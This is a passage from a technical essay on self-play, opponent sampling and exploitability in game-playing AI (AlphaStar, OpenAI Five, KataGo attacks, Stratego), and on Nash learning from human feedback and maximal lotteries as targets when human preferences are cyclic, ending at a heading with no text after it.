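The rule also changes what the learner improves. Equal sampling raises the average win rate, which can stay high while one opponent wins almost every game. Vinyals and colleagues describe their rule as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst result. This can be made exact for a frozen league if we consider only the part of the update that comes from winning and losing. With p = 2, the update is a sum of the gradients of the win rates, each weighted by (1 − x_B)². That sum points in the direction that lowers

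Σ (1 − x_B)³,

the sum of the cubed loss rates. In the example, the one hard opponent contributes 98% of this sum. Scaling the weights so that they add up to 1 changes only the length of the step. The sum is therefore a Lyapunov function for small, exact steps, even though the mixture of opponents changes after every update.

When a new player joins the league, the sum gains a term. This changes the function the learner is trying to lower, but all the old terms remain. AlphaStar's actual loss also included other parts, such as a penalty for departing from human play, so its updates followed this function only approximately.

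### How much did plain self-play forget?

Vinyals and colleagues compared the ways of choosing opponents in a smaller experiment with one map, one race, 10 billion training steps and only main agents. They measured Elo against a fixed set of test players. As a sign of forgetting, they also recorded the learner's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
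|---|---|---|
| Current version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritized | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half self-play, half prioritized | 1,540 | 71% |

The self-play agent had almost the highest Elo rating, even though on average some earlier version beat it more often than not. Adding prioritized opponents raised the rating by only 21 points, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of about 51% against the self-play agent under the formula that Vinyals and colleagues used. The agent's memory of how to beat earlier versions improved much more.

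Fictitious self-play forgot little but improved slowly. It spends many games on easy opponents, which puts it at a disadvantage when training steps are limited, and a longer run might have narrowed the gap. Its memory score may also overstate how well it retains skills, because each learner faced only its own past versions, and versions that were never strong are easier to keep beating.

The exploiters made a larger difference than the sampling rule:

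| Agents in the league | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents | 1,540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| All three types | 1,824 | 62% |

Relative population performance, given here as a percentage, is the score when two populations each play their best mixture of players. A league of only main agents had no mixture that did well against its rivals, even if its individual agents looked good. But the test players included league exploiters from the full training run, which may have favoured leagues that trained with similar agents.

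Vinyals and colleagues found no sign of cycling in the full league. At each point they computed an equilibrium mixture of all the players created so far, and most of the weight fell on recent ones. One player, for example, entered the mixture on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer agents had overtaken it. If training had cycled, old players would have kept returning to the mixture. The main exploiters also became less successful over time, although every learner had the same computing power throughout.

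AlphaStar then played anonymously on the game's public server and reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players. Anonymity kept opponents from studying it, and Vinyals and colleagues state that these games don't directly measure how exploitable it would be under repeated play. They had to stop an earlier test after 50 games because people had worked out which account was AlphaStar's.

### OpenAI Five and its past selves

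OpenAI used a simpler scheme for Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) report that their program, OpenAI Five, played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past ones. The past versions were meant to prevent what the researchers call strategy collapse, in which an agent needs only a narrow set of strategies to beat its predecessor and forgets how to handle other kinds of play.

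Each past version i has a score q_i, and the system picks it with a probability p_i proportional to e^(q_i). If the current agent beats version i, the score changes to

q_i − 0.01/(N·p_i),

where N is the number of past versions. If the current agent loses, the score stays the same. Every ten iterations the current agent joins the pool with a score equal to the highest one there.

Dividing by p_i keeps a version's score from falling faster just because the system picks it more often. The system picks version i in a fraction p_i of the games against past versions, so the two factors of p_i cancel on average. For each game against a past version, version i's score therefore falls by an average of 0.01/N times the current agent's win rate against version i. If there are two past versions with equal starting scores, and the current agent beats one 90% of the time and the other 45%, their scores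 differ by about 2.25 after 1,000 such games. The system is then over nine times as likely to pick the harder opponent.

Because scores never rise, this scheme reacts to forgetting more slowly than AlphaStar's. If the agent forgets how to beat an old version, that version's share of the games grows only as the other versions' scores fall.

OpenAI Five trained for ten months. It lost both of its matches at a major tournament in August 2018, then won all twelve games that Berner and colleagues list against professional teams from October onwards. The last two were against OG, the world champions, in April 2019. Both sides could use only 17 of the game's 117 characters.

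OpenAI then opened the program to the public for four days to see whether unusual play could beat it consistently. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 that the human side abandoned. Twenty-nine teams won a total of 42 games, so some teams won more than once.

These results don't show how much the past opponents helped. Berner and colleagues write that testing every choice separately was too expensive at this scale. Their training curve is also a weak test for forgetting. They rated each version against fixed reference agents, but tried to use only agents of similar skill, because those games give the most information about a rating. A version that had forgotten how to beat a much weaker opponent probably wouldn't have played that opponent during rating.

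Another result shows that the program was far from unbeatable. OpenAI trained a second agent from scratch on the final version of the game and code, taking two months and about a fifth of the computing power used for the first. It was still improving when OpenAI stopped the run. The second agent won over 98% of its games against the version that had defeated the world champions, so a best response to that version must win at least as often.

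### Why AlphaZero uses a single network

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Silver and colleagues introduced in 2018 for chess, shogi and Go, updated one network continuously and had no league. It also dropped a test used by its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, in which a new network was used to generate training games only if it had won more than 55% of its games against the previous best network.

The gate would have been little protection against cycling anyway, since a player that goes round the rock-paper-scissors cycle would pass it every time.

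Chess and Go may need less protection because neither player has hidden information. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that the best move in chess is the one that leads to the most valuable position, whereas with hidden information, the value of a choice also depends on what the player would have done in other circumstances. A poker player who never bluffs, for example, earns little from a strong hand, since opponents fold whenever that player bets. If the player starts to bluff, betting with a strong hand becomes more profitable, and opponents have reason to change their play again.

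In a finite game without hidden information, the value of each position under perfect play doesn't depend on how the players actually play. A program can learn the values of positions near the end of the game, then use them to judge earlier positions. The late-game values it has learned stay correct when its style of play changes.

In rough outline, AlphaZero's network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses these outputs to look ahead. The network then learns to suggest the moves the search preferred and to predict the winner. Its training examples come from its own games, so it learns little about positions that neither copy of the player would steer towards.

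The spinning-top hypothesis is also a reason for optimism, because it predicts few cycles among strong players. Go was therefore a good place to look for a counterexample.

### Beating KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's training closely follows AlphaZero's. They trained an adversary in games against a frozen copy of KataGo, using only the adversary's own moves as training data. When the adversary looked ahead, it queried KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, but it had no access to the network's parameters.

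KataGo was frozen, so training the adversary was ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed objective, the win rate against KataGo. The trained adversary approximates a best response, and its win rate gives a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. A copy of KataGo would win half its games against KataGo on average, so only a win rate above 50% is evidence of exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a 97% win rate means that exploitability is at least 0.94, out of a possible 1.

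Wang and colleagues reached that figure when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, where a visit is one step of the tree search. This is more than KataGo needs to outplay any human. When KataGo used 10 million visits, the adversary still won 72% of games. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring, because KataGo detects the danger too late. Researchers call this the cyclic attack because of the shape of the stones, not because of cycles in training. Human experts have learned to carry it out unaided, and it also works against other leading Go programs. In separate work that Wang and colleagues describe, Timbers and colleagues trained an adversary against a replica of AlphaZero, and the adversary won 65% of games at 800 visits.

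Yet the adversary that beats KataGo is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. In the formal version of the spinning-top hypothesis, a cycle can occur only within one layer, so KataGo, the adversary and ordinary amateurs must all share a layer. The hypothesis could still hold if the game narrows close to perfect play and KataGo is far from that level. But it would then be much less useful for self-play, because even superhuman strength would not put a learner in the region where a few opponents are enough.

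### Nine rounds of attack and defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developer trained it against the attack by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with such rings. The new networks coped well with the original adversary. But in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retrained the adversary against the May 2024 network, and it won 56% of games at 65,536 visits. They also found an unrelated attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, that beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits.

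Tseng and colleagues then alternated between training KataGo's network and training an adversary. In each round, they trained the network until it stopped improving against the latest adversary. The network played 18% of its training games against that adversary and the rest against itself. They then froze the network and trained the adversary to beat it. After nine rounds, they tested the final network against several opponents. The last column compares each opponent's total training with the final network's.

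| Opponent | Visits per move by the final network | Opponent's win rate | Opponent's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth adversary | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| New adversary, from an early starting point | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| The same new adversary | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| New adversary, from the original attacker | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| KataGo before any defence | 4,096 | 66% | 77% |

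The defence clearly had some effect. The original adversary kept winning without special help as KataGo searched more, but the new ones failed when the final network searched enough. At 65,536 visits, the ninth adversary won 42% of games, short of the 50% standard for proving exploitability.

The failure is still striking because these adversaries win by capturing rings that a human amateur could easily save. Tseng and colleagues argue that a robust program shouldn't lose in ways that people wouldn't. The defence also gave surprisingly little protection at low search. One new adversary won over 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 days of computing on a single graphics processor, which was less computing than the original adversary had needed to learn to beat the undefended KataGo.

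None of this looks like a cycle in training. With at least 16 visits per move, the network from each round usually beat all the earlier adversaries, and the adversaries usually beat all the earlier networks. In a cycle, the ninth network would have become vulnerable again to an attack that an earlier network had learned to stop. The network's training data included games from every previous round, which helps explain why it didn't forget. Nine rounds are too few to rule out a longer cycle, but so far both sides have made progress, and the attacker can still find new attacks.

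The players nevertheless form a cycle. The undefended KataGo beats the final network, the final network beats the original adversary, and the original adversary beats the undefended KataGo. Cyclic payoffs like these can cause training to cycle, but they didn't here because each round's target was the newest opponent and the mixture of games preserved old skills.

The loop made the final network harder for the known adversaries to beat, but weaker against a normal strong player. A developer has to decide how much average performance to give up for better worst-case performance. Tseng and colleagues deliberately accepted a larger loss of ordinary strength than KataGo's developer would.

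It isn't clear what would end the race between attacks and defences in Go. Attacking took 18 times as much computing power as defending, so a way to find attacks with less computing power would help. Tseng and colleagues trained a program with a transformer, the design behind language models, in place of KataGo's convolutional network, but a retrained adversary still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. They suspect self-play itself is the cause, because a program that only plays against itself may never explore the positions that expose its mistakes. They suggest leagues or DeepNash's method as possible remedies, but they didn't test either on Go.

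### Exploitability in smaller games

Go is too large to compute an exact best response, so the adversaries provide only lower bounds on exploitability. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) uses five games small enough for an exact calculation but large enough to need a neural network. They include a version of liar's dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 million and 27 million situations that a player can distinguish, and computing exploitability takes about a minute.

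Many researchers had assumed that ordinary policy gradient methods would fail in such games, because hidden information makes best responses cycle. They had based more elaborate methods on fictitious play and other procedures with convergence guarantees. Rudolph and colleagues tested seven algorithms with 50 settings each, running every setting three times per game. They then ran each algorithm's best five settings ten more times, for a total of 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each.

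The three ordinary policy gradient methods, including PPO, produced the least exploitable players overall. Neural Fictitious Self-Play and the method behind DeepNash sometimes came close but usually did worse. A method that trains best responses to an equilibrium of its past players did badly in most games, though in one it occasionally found an exact equilibrium.

These methods are simple, but they are not the plain gradient steps that circle in rock-paper-scissors. One of them, magnetic mirror descent, chooses the next policy π to maximise

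average value − α·KL(π ‖ ρ) − (1/η)·KL(π ‖ π_now).

The first penalty pulls the policy towards a reference ρ, usually one that picks every action equally often, and the second keeps it close to the current policy π_now. PPO's bonus for randomness and its clipping are rough equivalents. Rudolph and colleagues suggest that earlier comparisons may have understated PPO's performance by using too small a bonus, since the values that work in single-player tasks are lower than those that work here. On this account, strong enough regularization provides much of the benefit that others had expected from a store of past opponents.

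Rudolph and colleagues don't claim to have settled the matter. They tested only one example of each rival family, and four of their five games are quite similar. Preliminary runs suggested that all the algorithms would keep improving after 10 million steps, so the ranking might change with longer training. The researchers had also predicted the winners before the experiment and chose the settings for every method, which could have biased the comparison. They tried to offset this risk by publishing all the runs. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that tuned policy gradients can compete, but weaker evidence that the alternatives can't.

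### Stratego and Generals.io

Sokota and colleagues applied the same idea to Stratego with a program called Ataraxos. They started training with strong regularization and large updates, then reduced both together. Weakening the regularization matters because a strong pull towards random play would hold back a good player, but weaker regularization requires smaller updates, as in the xy game with friction.

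Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars to train. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, and would be paid for each win. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship. Perolat and colleagues reported that DeepNash had reached only the top three on an online Stratego platform.

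A league was also not needed for superhuman play in at least one real-time strategy game. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program to play Generals.io, which is much simpler than StarCraft II but also hides most of the map. They used policy gradient self-play and rewarded only winning, and training took seven days on four graphics processors. The program came first in all ten weekly rankings of a public ladder and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

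A running average of the network's recent parameters consistently played better than the latest parameters. Averaging parameters may simply smooth out the noise of individual updates. It is different from averaging strategies, which brings players close to equilibrium when their strategies cycle.

A long series against skilled people tests exploitability better than a single match, because someone who finds a reliable weakness can use it again. But KataGo's record suggests that it can still miss a lot. Training an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo produced the ring attack, which people learned afterwards. Twenty games against a world champion can't rule out a similar weakness in Ataraxos, and neither can 256 games against the best player of Generals.io.

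## What is the target when human preferences run in a cycle?

When preferences run in a cycle, every answer loses to some other answer, so there is no best answer to use as the target. The target can instead be a mixture of answers that wins at least half its comparisons with any rival. This mixture is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two language models compete to give the answer a judge prefers. The usual training method, which gives each answer a score, doesn't target this mixture.

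### One score per answer

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People known as annotators see two answers to a prompt and choose the one they prefer. As Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) explain in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, developers then train a reward model, which gives each answer y a score r(y), to predict these choices. It normally uses the Bradley–Terry formula,

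P(y ≻ y′) = s(r(y) − r(y′)),

where P(y ≻ y′) is the probability that a random annotator prefers y to y′, and s is the sigmoid function. The loss for each comparison is −ln s(r(winner) − r(loser)). Finally, the language model learns by reinforcement learning to give answers with high scores. The formula is the Elo formula in different units.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. Annotators prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 80% of the time. No set of scores can match this cycle, because score differences add up to zero around a loop, as the Elo differences did for Ana, Ben and Cleo.

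A cycle like this can arise even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks three colours red, blue, green, a second ranks them green, red, blue, and a third ranks them blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle.

Developers can still fit scores to cyclic preferences. The loss is lowest when each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, and prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 60% and C to A 80%, then A averages 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 wins over its two pairings, B averages 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, and C averages 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. C therefore gets the highest score, and the fitted formula predicts that C beats B 60% of the time, even though annotators prefer B to C 60% of the time.

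*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey, identifies this ranking by average wins as the Borda rule, an 18th-century voting method. The match is exact if there are unlimited comparisons and each answer can have any score. Some developers first replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, in which case A, B and C each win one contest and their scores tie.

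### A reward that moves with the policy

An answer's Borda score depends on which other answers it is compared with. In RLHF, the language model often generates the answers that annotators compare, so a change in the model can change the fitted reward. The table shows how often each answer beats a random answer from the model, counting a comparison with itself as half a win.

| The model's answers | A wins | B wins | C wins | Highest score |
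|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% A, 10% B, 10% C | 49% | 35% | 73% | C |
| 10% A, 10% B, 80% C | 28% | 56% | 52% | B |
| 10% A, 80% B, 10% C | 63% | 49% | 45% | A |
| 1/6 A, 1/2 B, 1/3 C | 50% | 50% | 50% | All equal |

Suppose developers repeatedly fit a new reward model to the latest answers and then train the language model to give mostly the top-scoring answer. The language model will go from mostly A to mostly C, then mostly B, and back to mostly A. Each reward model is a fixed objective while it is in use, but the successive reward models share no standard. Only the mixture in the last row gives no reason to change, so it is performatively stable, like the bread trader's output of 4/3. Full retraining from any other row won't reach it.

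*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proposes replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates the probability that people prefer the first. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this estimate doesn't depend on how often each pair appears in the training data. The same is true of a reward model if the Bradley–Terry formula fits the preferences exactly, which it can't do when preferences run in a cycle. With limited data, both models will be less accurate on pairs that annotators rarely see.

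### The preference game

The preference model defines a game between two policies. Each policy gives an answer to the same prompt, and the first policy's payoff is P(π ≻ π′), the probability that a judge prefers its answer. The second policy's payoff is 1 minus this. Subtracting ½ from both payoffs turns this into a symmetric zero-sum game, so it has an equilibrium strategy that solves

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

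In the example, suppose a policy answers A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. An opponent that always answers A beats this policy with probability ½ + 0.2b − 0.3c, one that always answers B with probability ½ − 0.2a + 0.1c, and one that always answers C with probability ½ + 0.3a − 0.1b. All three equal ½ when b = 3a and c = 2a, so the equilibrium is 1/6 A, 1/2 B and 1/3 C. A policy that always gives C, the answer the reward model scores highest, wins only 40% of the time against one that always answers B.

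*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) calls this strategy the von Neumann winner and traces the idea to Kreweras (1965) and Dudík and colleagues (2015). Social choice theorists, who study how groups combine their members' preferences, call it a maximal lottery. They define it through majority margins, which here are 40 points for A over B, 20 for B over C and 60 for C over A. A lottery is maximal if its average margin against every other lottery is at least zero. Each margin is twice the corresponding payoff in the zero-sum game, so the two definitions give the same mixtures. If one answer beats every other, the maximal lottery always chooses it.

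A cycle therefore means that no fixed set of scores for the answers can agree with every majority, but the policy can still have a fixed objective. That objective is its worst-case win rate, which depends only on the policy as long as the preferences stay the same. The policy's exploitability is ½ minus that rate.

Even when preferences don't run in a cycle, the model with the highest average reward may not win the most comparisons, as Munos and colleagues point out. Suppose one model's answers always score 1, while another's score 10 a fifth of the time and 0 otherwise. The second model has twice the average reward, but by the Bradley–Terry formula it loses 58% of comparisons with the first. The conflict disappears if a model can choose any answer to each prompt, because always giving the highest-scoring answer then maximises both average reward and win rate.

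### Nash-MD step by step

Munos and colleagues call their approach Nash learning from human feedback. They regularize the game as Perolat and colleagues did, with a KL penalty of strength τ for departing from a reference model μ. The game again has a single equilibrium as a result. In the example, if μ gives each answer equally often and τ is 0.1, the equilibrium is 19.6% A, 36.6% B and 43.8% C.

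Their algorithm, Nash-MD (for mirror descent), repeats two steps. The first blends the current policy with the reference:

π_mix(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ητ)·μ(y)^(ητ),

where η is the step size and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The second step raises the probability of answers that do well against the blend:

π_new(y) ∝ π_mix(y)·exp(η·P(y ≻ π_mix)).

Suppose the policy and the reference both start with one third each on A, B and C, and η is 1. C has the highest win rate against the blend, so the first update gives 32.2% A, 32.2% B and 35.6% C. C is now more common, which helps B and hurts A, and the second update gives 31.0% A, 31.3% B and 37.7% C.

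Munos and colleagues prove that each update satisfies

KL(π* ‖ π_new) ≤ (1 − ητ)·KL(π* ‖ π) + 2η²,

where π* is the equilibrium of the regularized game. The last term means that the divergence is guaranteed to fall only while it is above 2η/τ, so it isn't quite a Lyapunov function for a fixed step size. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the divergence after T updates is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), and the last iterate converges. With τ = 0.1, a guaranteed divergence of 0.01 takes about 80,000 updates.

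A language model has too many possible answers for these formulas, so the practical version uses a policy gradient. The model samples an answer y, an opponent samples y′, and the gradient of ln π_θ(y) gets the weight

P(y ≻ y′) − ½ − τ·ln(π_θ(y)/μ(y)).

The opponent is a blend of the current model and the starting model, which also serves as the reference. The starting model's share, β, can range from 0 (self-play) to 1 (training against a fixed opponent).

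Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text and had a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, judge the summaries. The table gives some of the win rates.

| Model | Against the starting model | Against RLHF | Against self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 99.0% | – | 51.1% |
| Self-play (β = 0) | 98.3% | 48.9% | – |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% | 59.2% |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% | 31.0% |
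| Fixed opponent (β = 1) | 94.3% | 14.8% | 21.1% |

The model trained only to beat the starting model was the worst of all the trained models at doing so, probably because even mediocre answers soon beat a weak opponent, which leaves little signal for further improvement. Munos and colleagues don't claim that the experiment shows Nash learning to be better than RLHF. The two methods used different learned judges, and they didn't tune each method's settings.

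### Which equilibrium do the methods reach?

Later methods differ in whether they reach the equilibrium of the regularized game or the original one, and in whether the last iterate converges or only the average does. The average is of little use for large models, because running it would mean storing every past version. The table is based mainly on a comparison in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025).

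| Method | Equilibrium | What converges |
|---|---|---|
| SPO and SPPO (self-play) | Original | Average iterate |
| ONPO | Original | Average iterate |
| Nash-MD | Regularized | Last iterate |
| INPO | Regularized | Last iterate, if training stays close to the reference |
| MPO | Regularized, and eventually the original | Last iterate |
| EGPO | Regularized or original | Last iterate |
| Proximal self-play | Regularized | Last iterate |

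EGPO counters cycling with a look-ahead step. It takes a trial step, measures each answer's win rate against the trial policy, then returns to the starting point and uses those win rates for the real step. In the xy game, a plain step of 0.1 multiplies the distance from the centre by 1.005, while a look-ahead step of the same size multiplies it by 0.995. Zhou and colleagues prove that EGPO's distance from the regularized equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per update. Coming within ε of the original equilibrium takes a number of updates roughly proportional to 1/ε. If the estimated win rates are noisy, EGPO converges just as fast, but only to within a distance that depends on the noise.

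Their proof assumes that each answer has its own adjustable parameter, which isn't true of a neural network. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) analyses self-play for a wider class of policies. It measures progress by exploitability in the regularized game, which compares the policy with a best response that changes after every update. The proof for plain self-play controls this change by requiring a strong enough penalty and, when the gradients are noisy, batches that grow during training.

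Proximal self-play adds a second penalty, for departing from a recent copy of the policy, which removes the condition on the first penalty. It approximately solves the game with both penalties, replaces the copy with the solution and repeats. Its target is still the equilibrium of the game with only the first penalty, whereas Perolat and colleagues' procedure approaches the equilibrium of the original game.

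The practical version, Nash Prox, uses a running average of the model's parameters as the recent copy. In a simulated preference game, it ended with lower exploitability than the other methods, whose exploitability sometimes rose during training. In a test with a 4-billion-parameter language model, it won 56.3% of comparisons against online IPO, which is equivalent to plain self-play, and 53.4% against online DPO, which assumes the Bradley–Terry formula. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD and EGPO out of this test because each setting would have taken about 1,000 GPU hours.

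### The case for maximal lotteries

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, argue for this target, the maximal lottery, because it has properties that social choice theorists want in a voting rule. It always chooses an answer that beats each of the others in a majority vote, including any answer that a majority ranks first. Adding an exact copy of an answer changes only how the copies share their probability.

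They tested these properties by training a 2-billion-parameter model to name a favourite colour, using datasets of 2,048 artificial comparisons each. In the first dataset, two fifths of the population ranked the colours red, green, blue, and three fifths ranked them blue, red, green. The RLHF model nearly always answered red because red had the highest Borda score, even though a majority ranked blue first. The self-play model nearly always answered blue. When they removed green, the RLHF model switched to blue and the self-play model still answered blue. When the preferences formed a three-way cycle, the self-play model gave each colour about a third of the time, while the RLHF model settled on green.

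These results show that the algorithms can behave as the theory predicts when there are three possible one-word answers, but not that people would prefer the resulting models on realistic prompts.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues also say that maximal lotteries are independent of irrelevant alternatives "in a probabilistic sense". This is weaker than it may sound, because the relative probabilities of two options can still depend on a third. In the A, B and C example, the lottery is three times as likely to choose B as A, but if C is removed, it always chooses A, even though the majority between A and B is unchanged.

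The equilibrium also has the advantage of changing gradually as the population changes. Munos and colleagues describe a population of three nearly equal groups whose combined preferences form a cycle. If the first group shrinks from just over a third of the population to just under a third, the best policy under the reward model switches from always giving one answer to always giving another. The equilibrium policy still gives each of the three answers about a third of the time.

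Halpern and colleagues also report a guarantee about average satisfaction. Suppose each annotator's satisfaction with each answer is between 0 and 1, and a number k measures how reliably annotators choose the answer that satisfies them more. When k is large and each annotator makes one anonymous comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 2/k of the best possible average satisfaction. Maximal lotteries achieve this guarantee, but maximising a Bradley–Terry reward achieves no more than about 1/k in the worst case.

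### Objections to the target

A model that follows a maximal lottery may give different answers to the same question. That seems reasonable for a question about a favourite colour, but less so for medical or legal advice, where two people with the same problem might expect the same answer. Halpern and colleagues see the mixture as a record of unresolved disagreement, but someone who gets one answer can't see the mixture.

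Majority rule can also override a minority with much more at stake. In the first colour experiment, two fifths of the population ranked blue last and nobody ranked red last, so one could see RLHF's answer as a reasonable compromise. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda rule tends to favour such compromises, which its critics consider bland.

Comparisons don't record how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues give an example where one answer is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Each answer wins half the comparisons, so no method can determine from this result which has broader support. They report that, under some assumptions about the population, two comparisons per annotator can be enough to recover this information.

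Adding a near-copy of an answer can change a maximal lottery, even though adding an exact copy doesn't affect it. If one answer beats all the others and developers add a rewording that beats it 50.1% of the time, all the probability may move to the rewording. A tiny margin can therefore matter a lot, although the shift is harmless when the two versions mean the same thing.

The regularized equilibrium also depends on the reference model. Suppose the reference answers A 90% of the time and B and C 5% of the time each. With τ = 0.1, the equilibrium is about 52% A, 5% B and 43% C, although the von Neumann winner chooses A only a sixth of the time. Annotators would prefer C to this policy's answer 65% of the time. A developer may want to stay close to a trusted reference, but then the reference as well as the annotators' preferences determines the result.

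### How common are cycles?

Some of the case for Nash learning doesn't depend on cycles. The two methods gave different answers even in the first colour experiment, which had no cycles. But cycles are the main reason for wanting a mixture of answers, so it matters how often they occur.

The papers that propose these methods mostly cite older research as evidence that cycles can occur. Munos and colleagues cite Tversky (1969) and Klimenko (2015), and Zhou and colleagues cite May (1954) for cycles in the preferences of groups. That research makes cycles plausible, but it doesn't show how common they are in comparisons of language models' answers. Many training datasets can't show this either, because they have only one preferred and one rejected answer per prompt, and a cycle needs at least three answers.

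Random choices also produce cycles. If three answers are equally good and a judge decides each comparison by a coin flip, two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles. A study that found cycles in 25% of triples might therefore have found only noise.

With enough repeated judgments, the size of a cycle can also show that some individuals are inconsistent. Someone with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so if everyone is consistent, the three percentages add up to at most 200. In the A, B and C example they add up to 210, so at least a tenth of the annotators must have cyclic preferences of their own.

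Two of the experiments provide a little evidence about cycles in model judges' preferences. Munos and colleagues compared 14 models in pairs, and the Nash-MD model with β = 0.125 beat all the others, so there was no cycle at the top. Three of the other models did form a cycle. RLHF beat self-play 51.1% of the time, self-play beat an averaged version of another method 51.2% of the time, and that version beat RLHF 51.0% of the time. Margins this small could easily be due to chance. The four models that Tiapkin and colleagues compared formed a consistent ranking.

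Both experiments averaged over many prompts, which could hide cycles among the answers to a single prompt. A better test would take many sets of three answers, have both people and model judges compare every pair in each set several times, and compare the number of cycles with the number expected from noise alone.

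## What is the objective when developers change it during training?

The final loss is usually the best candidate for the objective because it stays the same throughout training. However, each update follows the loss in use at that step, and the result of training can depend on the whole schedule of changes.

### A schedule that doesn't affect the result

Developers often reward a policy for acting randomly early in training, so that it keeps trying different actions, and then phase this bonus out. The usual measure of randomness is entropy. If a policy chooses the left of two slot machines with probability p, its entropy is

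H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is 0 if the policy always makes the same choice and highest at p = 0.5. Suppose again that the left machine pays 1, the right pays 0, and p is the sigmoid s(θ). With an entropy bonus of weight b, the objective is p + b·H(p), and its slope with respect to θ is

p(1 − p)(1 − bθ).

The slope is zero at θ = 1/b, so the best probability is s(1/b). This is 0.731 for b = 1, 0.881 for b = 0.5 and over 0.9999 for b = 0.1. With b = 1, the best policy still plays the worthless machine 27% of the time. As b falls to 0, the best probability approaches p = 1, which maximizes the reward alone.

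The bonus helps a policy that starts badly. At p = 0.01, the slope of the reward alone is 0.0099, and adding a bonus of weight b = 1 makes the slope 5.6 times as large. Each of these objectives has a single peak, so the policy approaches p = 1 from any starting point once the bonus is gone. But it may get worse first. For example, a policy that starts at p = 0.9 with b = 1 initially falls towards p = 0.731.

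In practice, the bonus may never disappear. Berner and colleagues lowered its weight from 0.01 to 0.001 while training OpenAI Five, so the final loss still included it.

### A schedule that decides the result

The loss f(x) = (x² − 1)² + 0.3x has two valleys. The better one is at x = −1.04, where the loss is −0.305, and the worse one is at x = 0.96, where it is 0.294. A ridge at x = 0.075 separates them. Gradient descent from x = 0 starts to the left of the ridge and reaches the better valley.

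Suppose that developers add the term −b·x to the loss and slowly lower b from 1 to 0. The slope at x = 0 is now −0.7 instead of 0.3, so x moves right, crosses the ridge and approaches 1.08. As b falls, x drifts back to 0.96 and stays there. Both runs end with the same loss function, but the second run ends in the worse valley.

The timing of the change can determine which valley x ends in. With a step size of 0.01, keeping b at 1 for nine steps and then removing the term leaves x at 0.074, just short of the ridge, so it slides back to the better valley. Removing the term after ten steps leaves x at 0.084, past the ridge, and it ends in the worse valley.

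Changing the loss on a schedule can also help training reach a better minimum. Plain gradient descent from x = 0.5 ends in the worse minimum, but adding 2x to the loss and slowly fading it out takes x to the better one.

One could try to make the schedule itself the objective by treating the time t as an extra parameter that rises at a constant rate. In the run with the term −b·x, the update direction for x and t is then (b(t) − f′(x), 1). While b is changing, the first component changes with t but the second doesn't change with x, so the update fails the symmetry test and has no potential. The function −t is technically a strict Lyapunov function because it always falls, but it would fall just as steadily if training were making the model worse.

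Developers may not fix the schedule in advance. Berner and colleagues changed several settings of OpenAI Five when improvement levelled off, kept the changes that seemed to work and reversed others. For their later run from scratch, they planned a simpler schedule that changed only four settings.

### Rewards that leave the best policies unchanged

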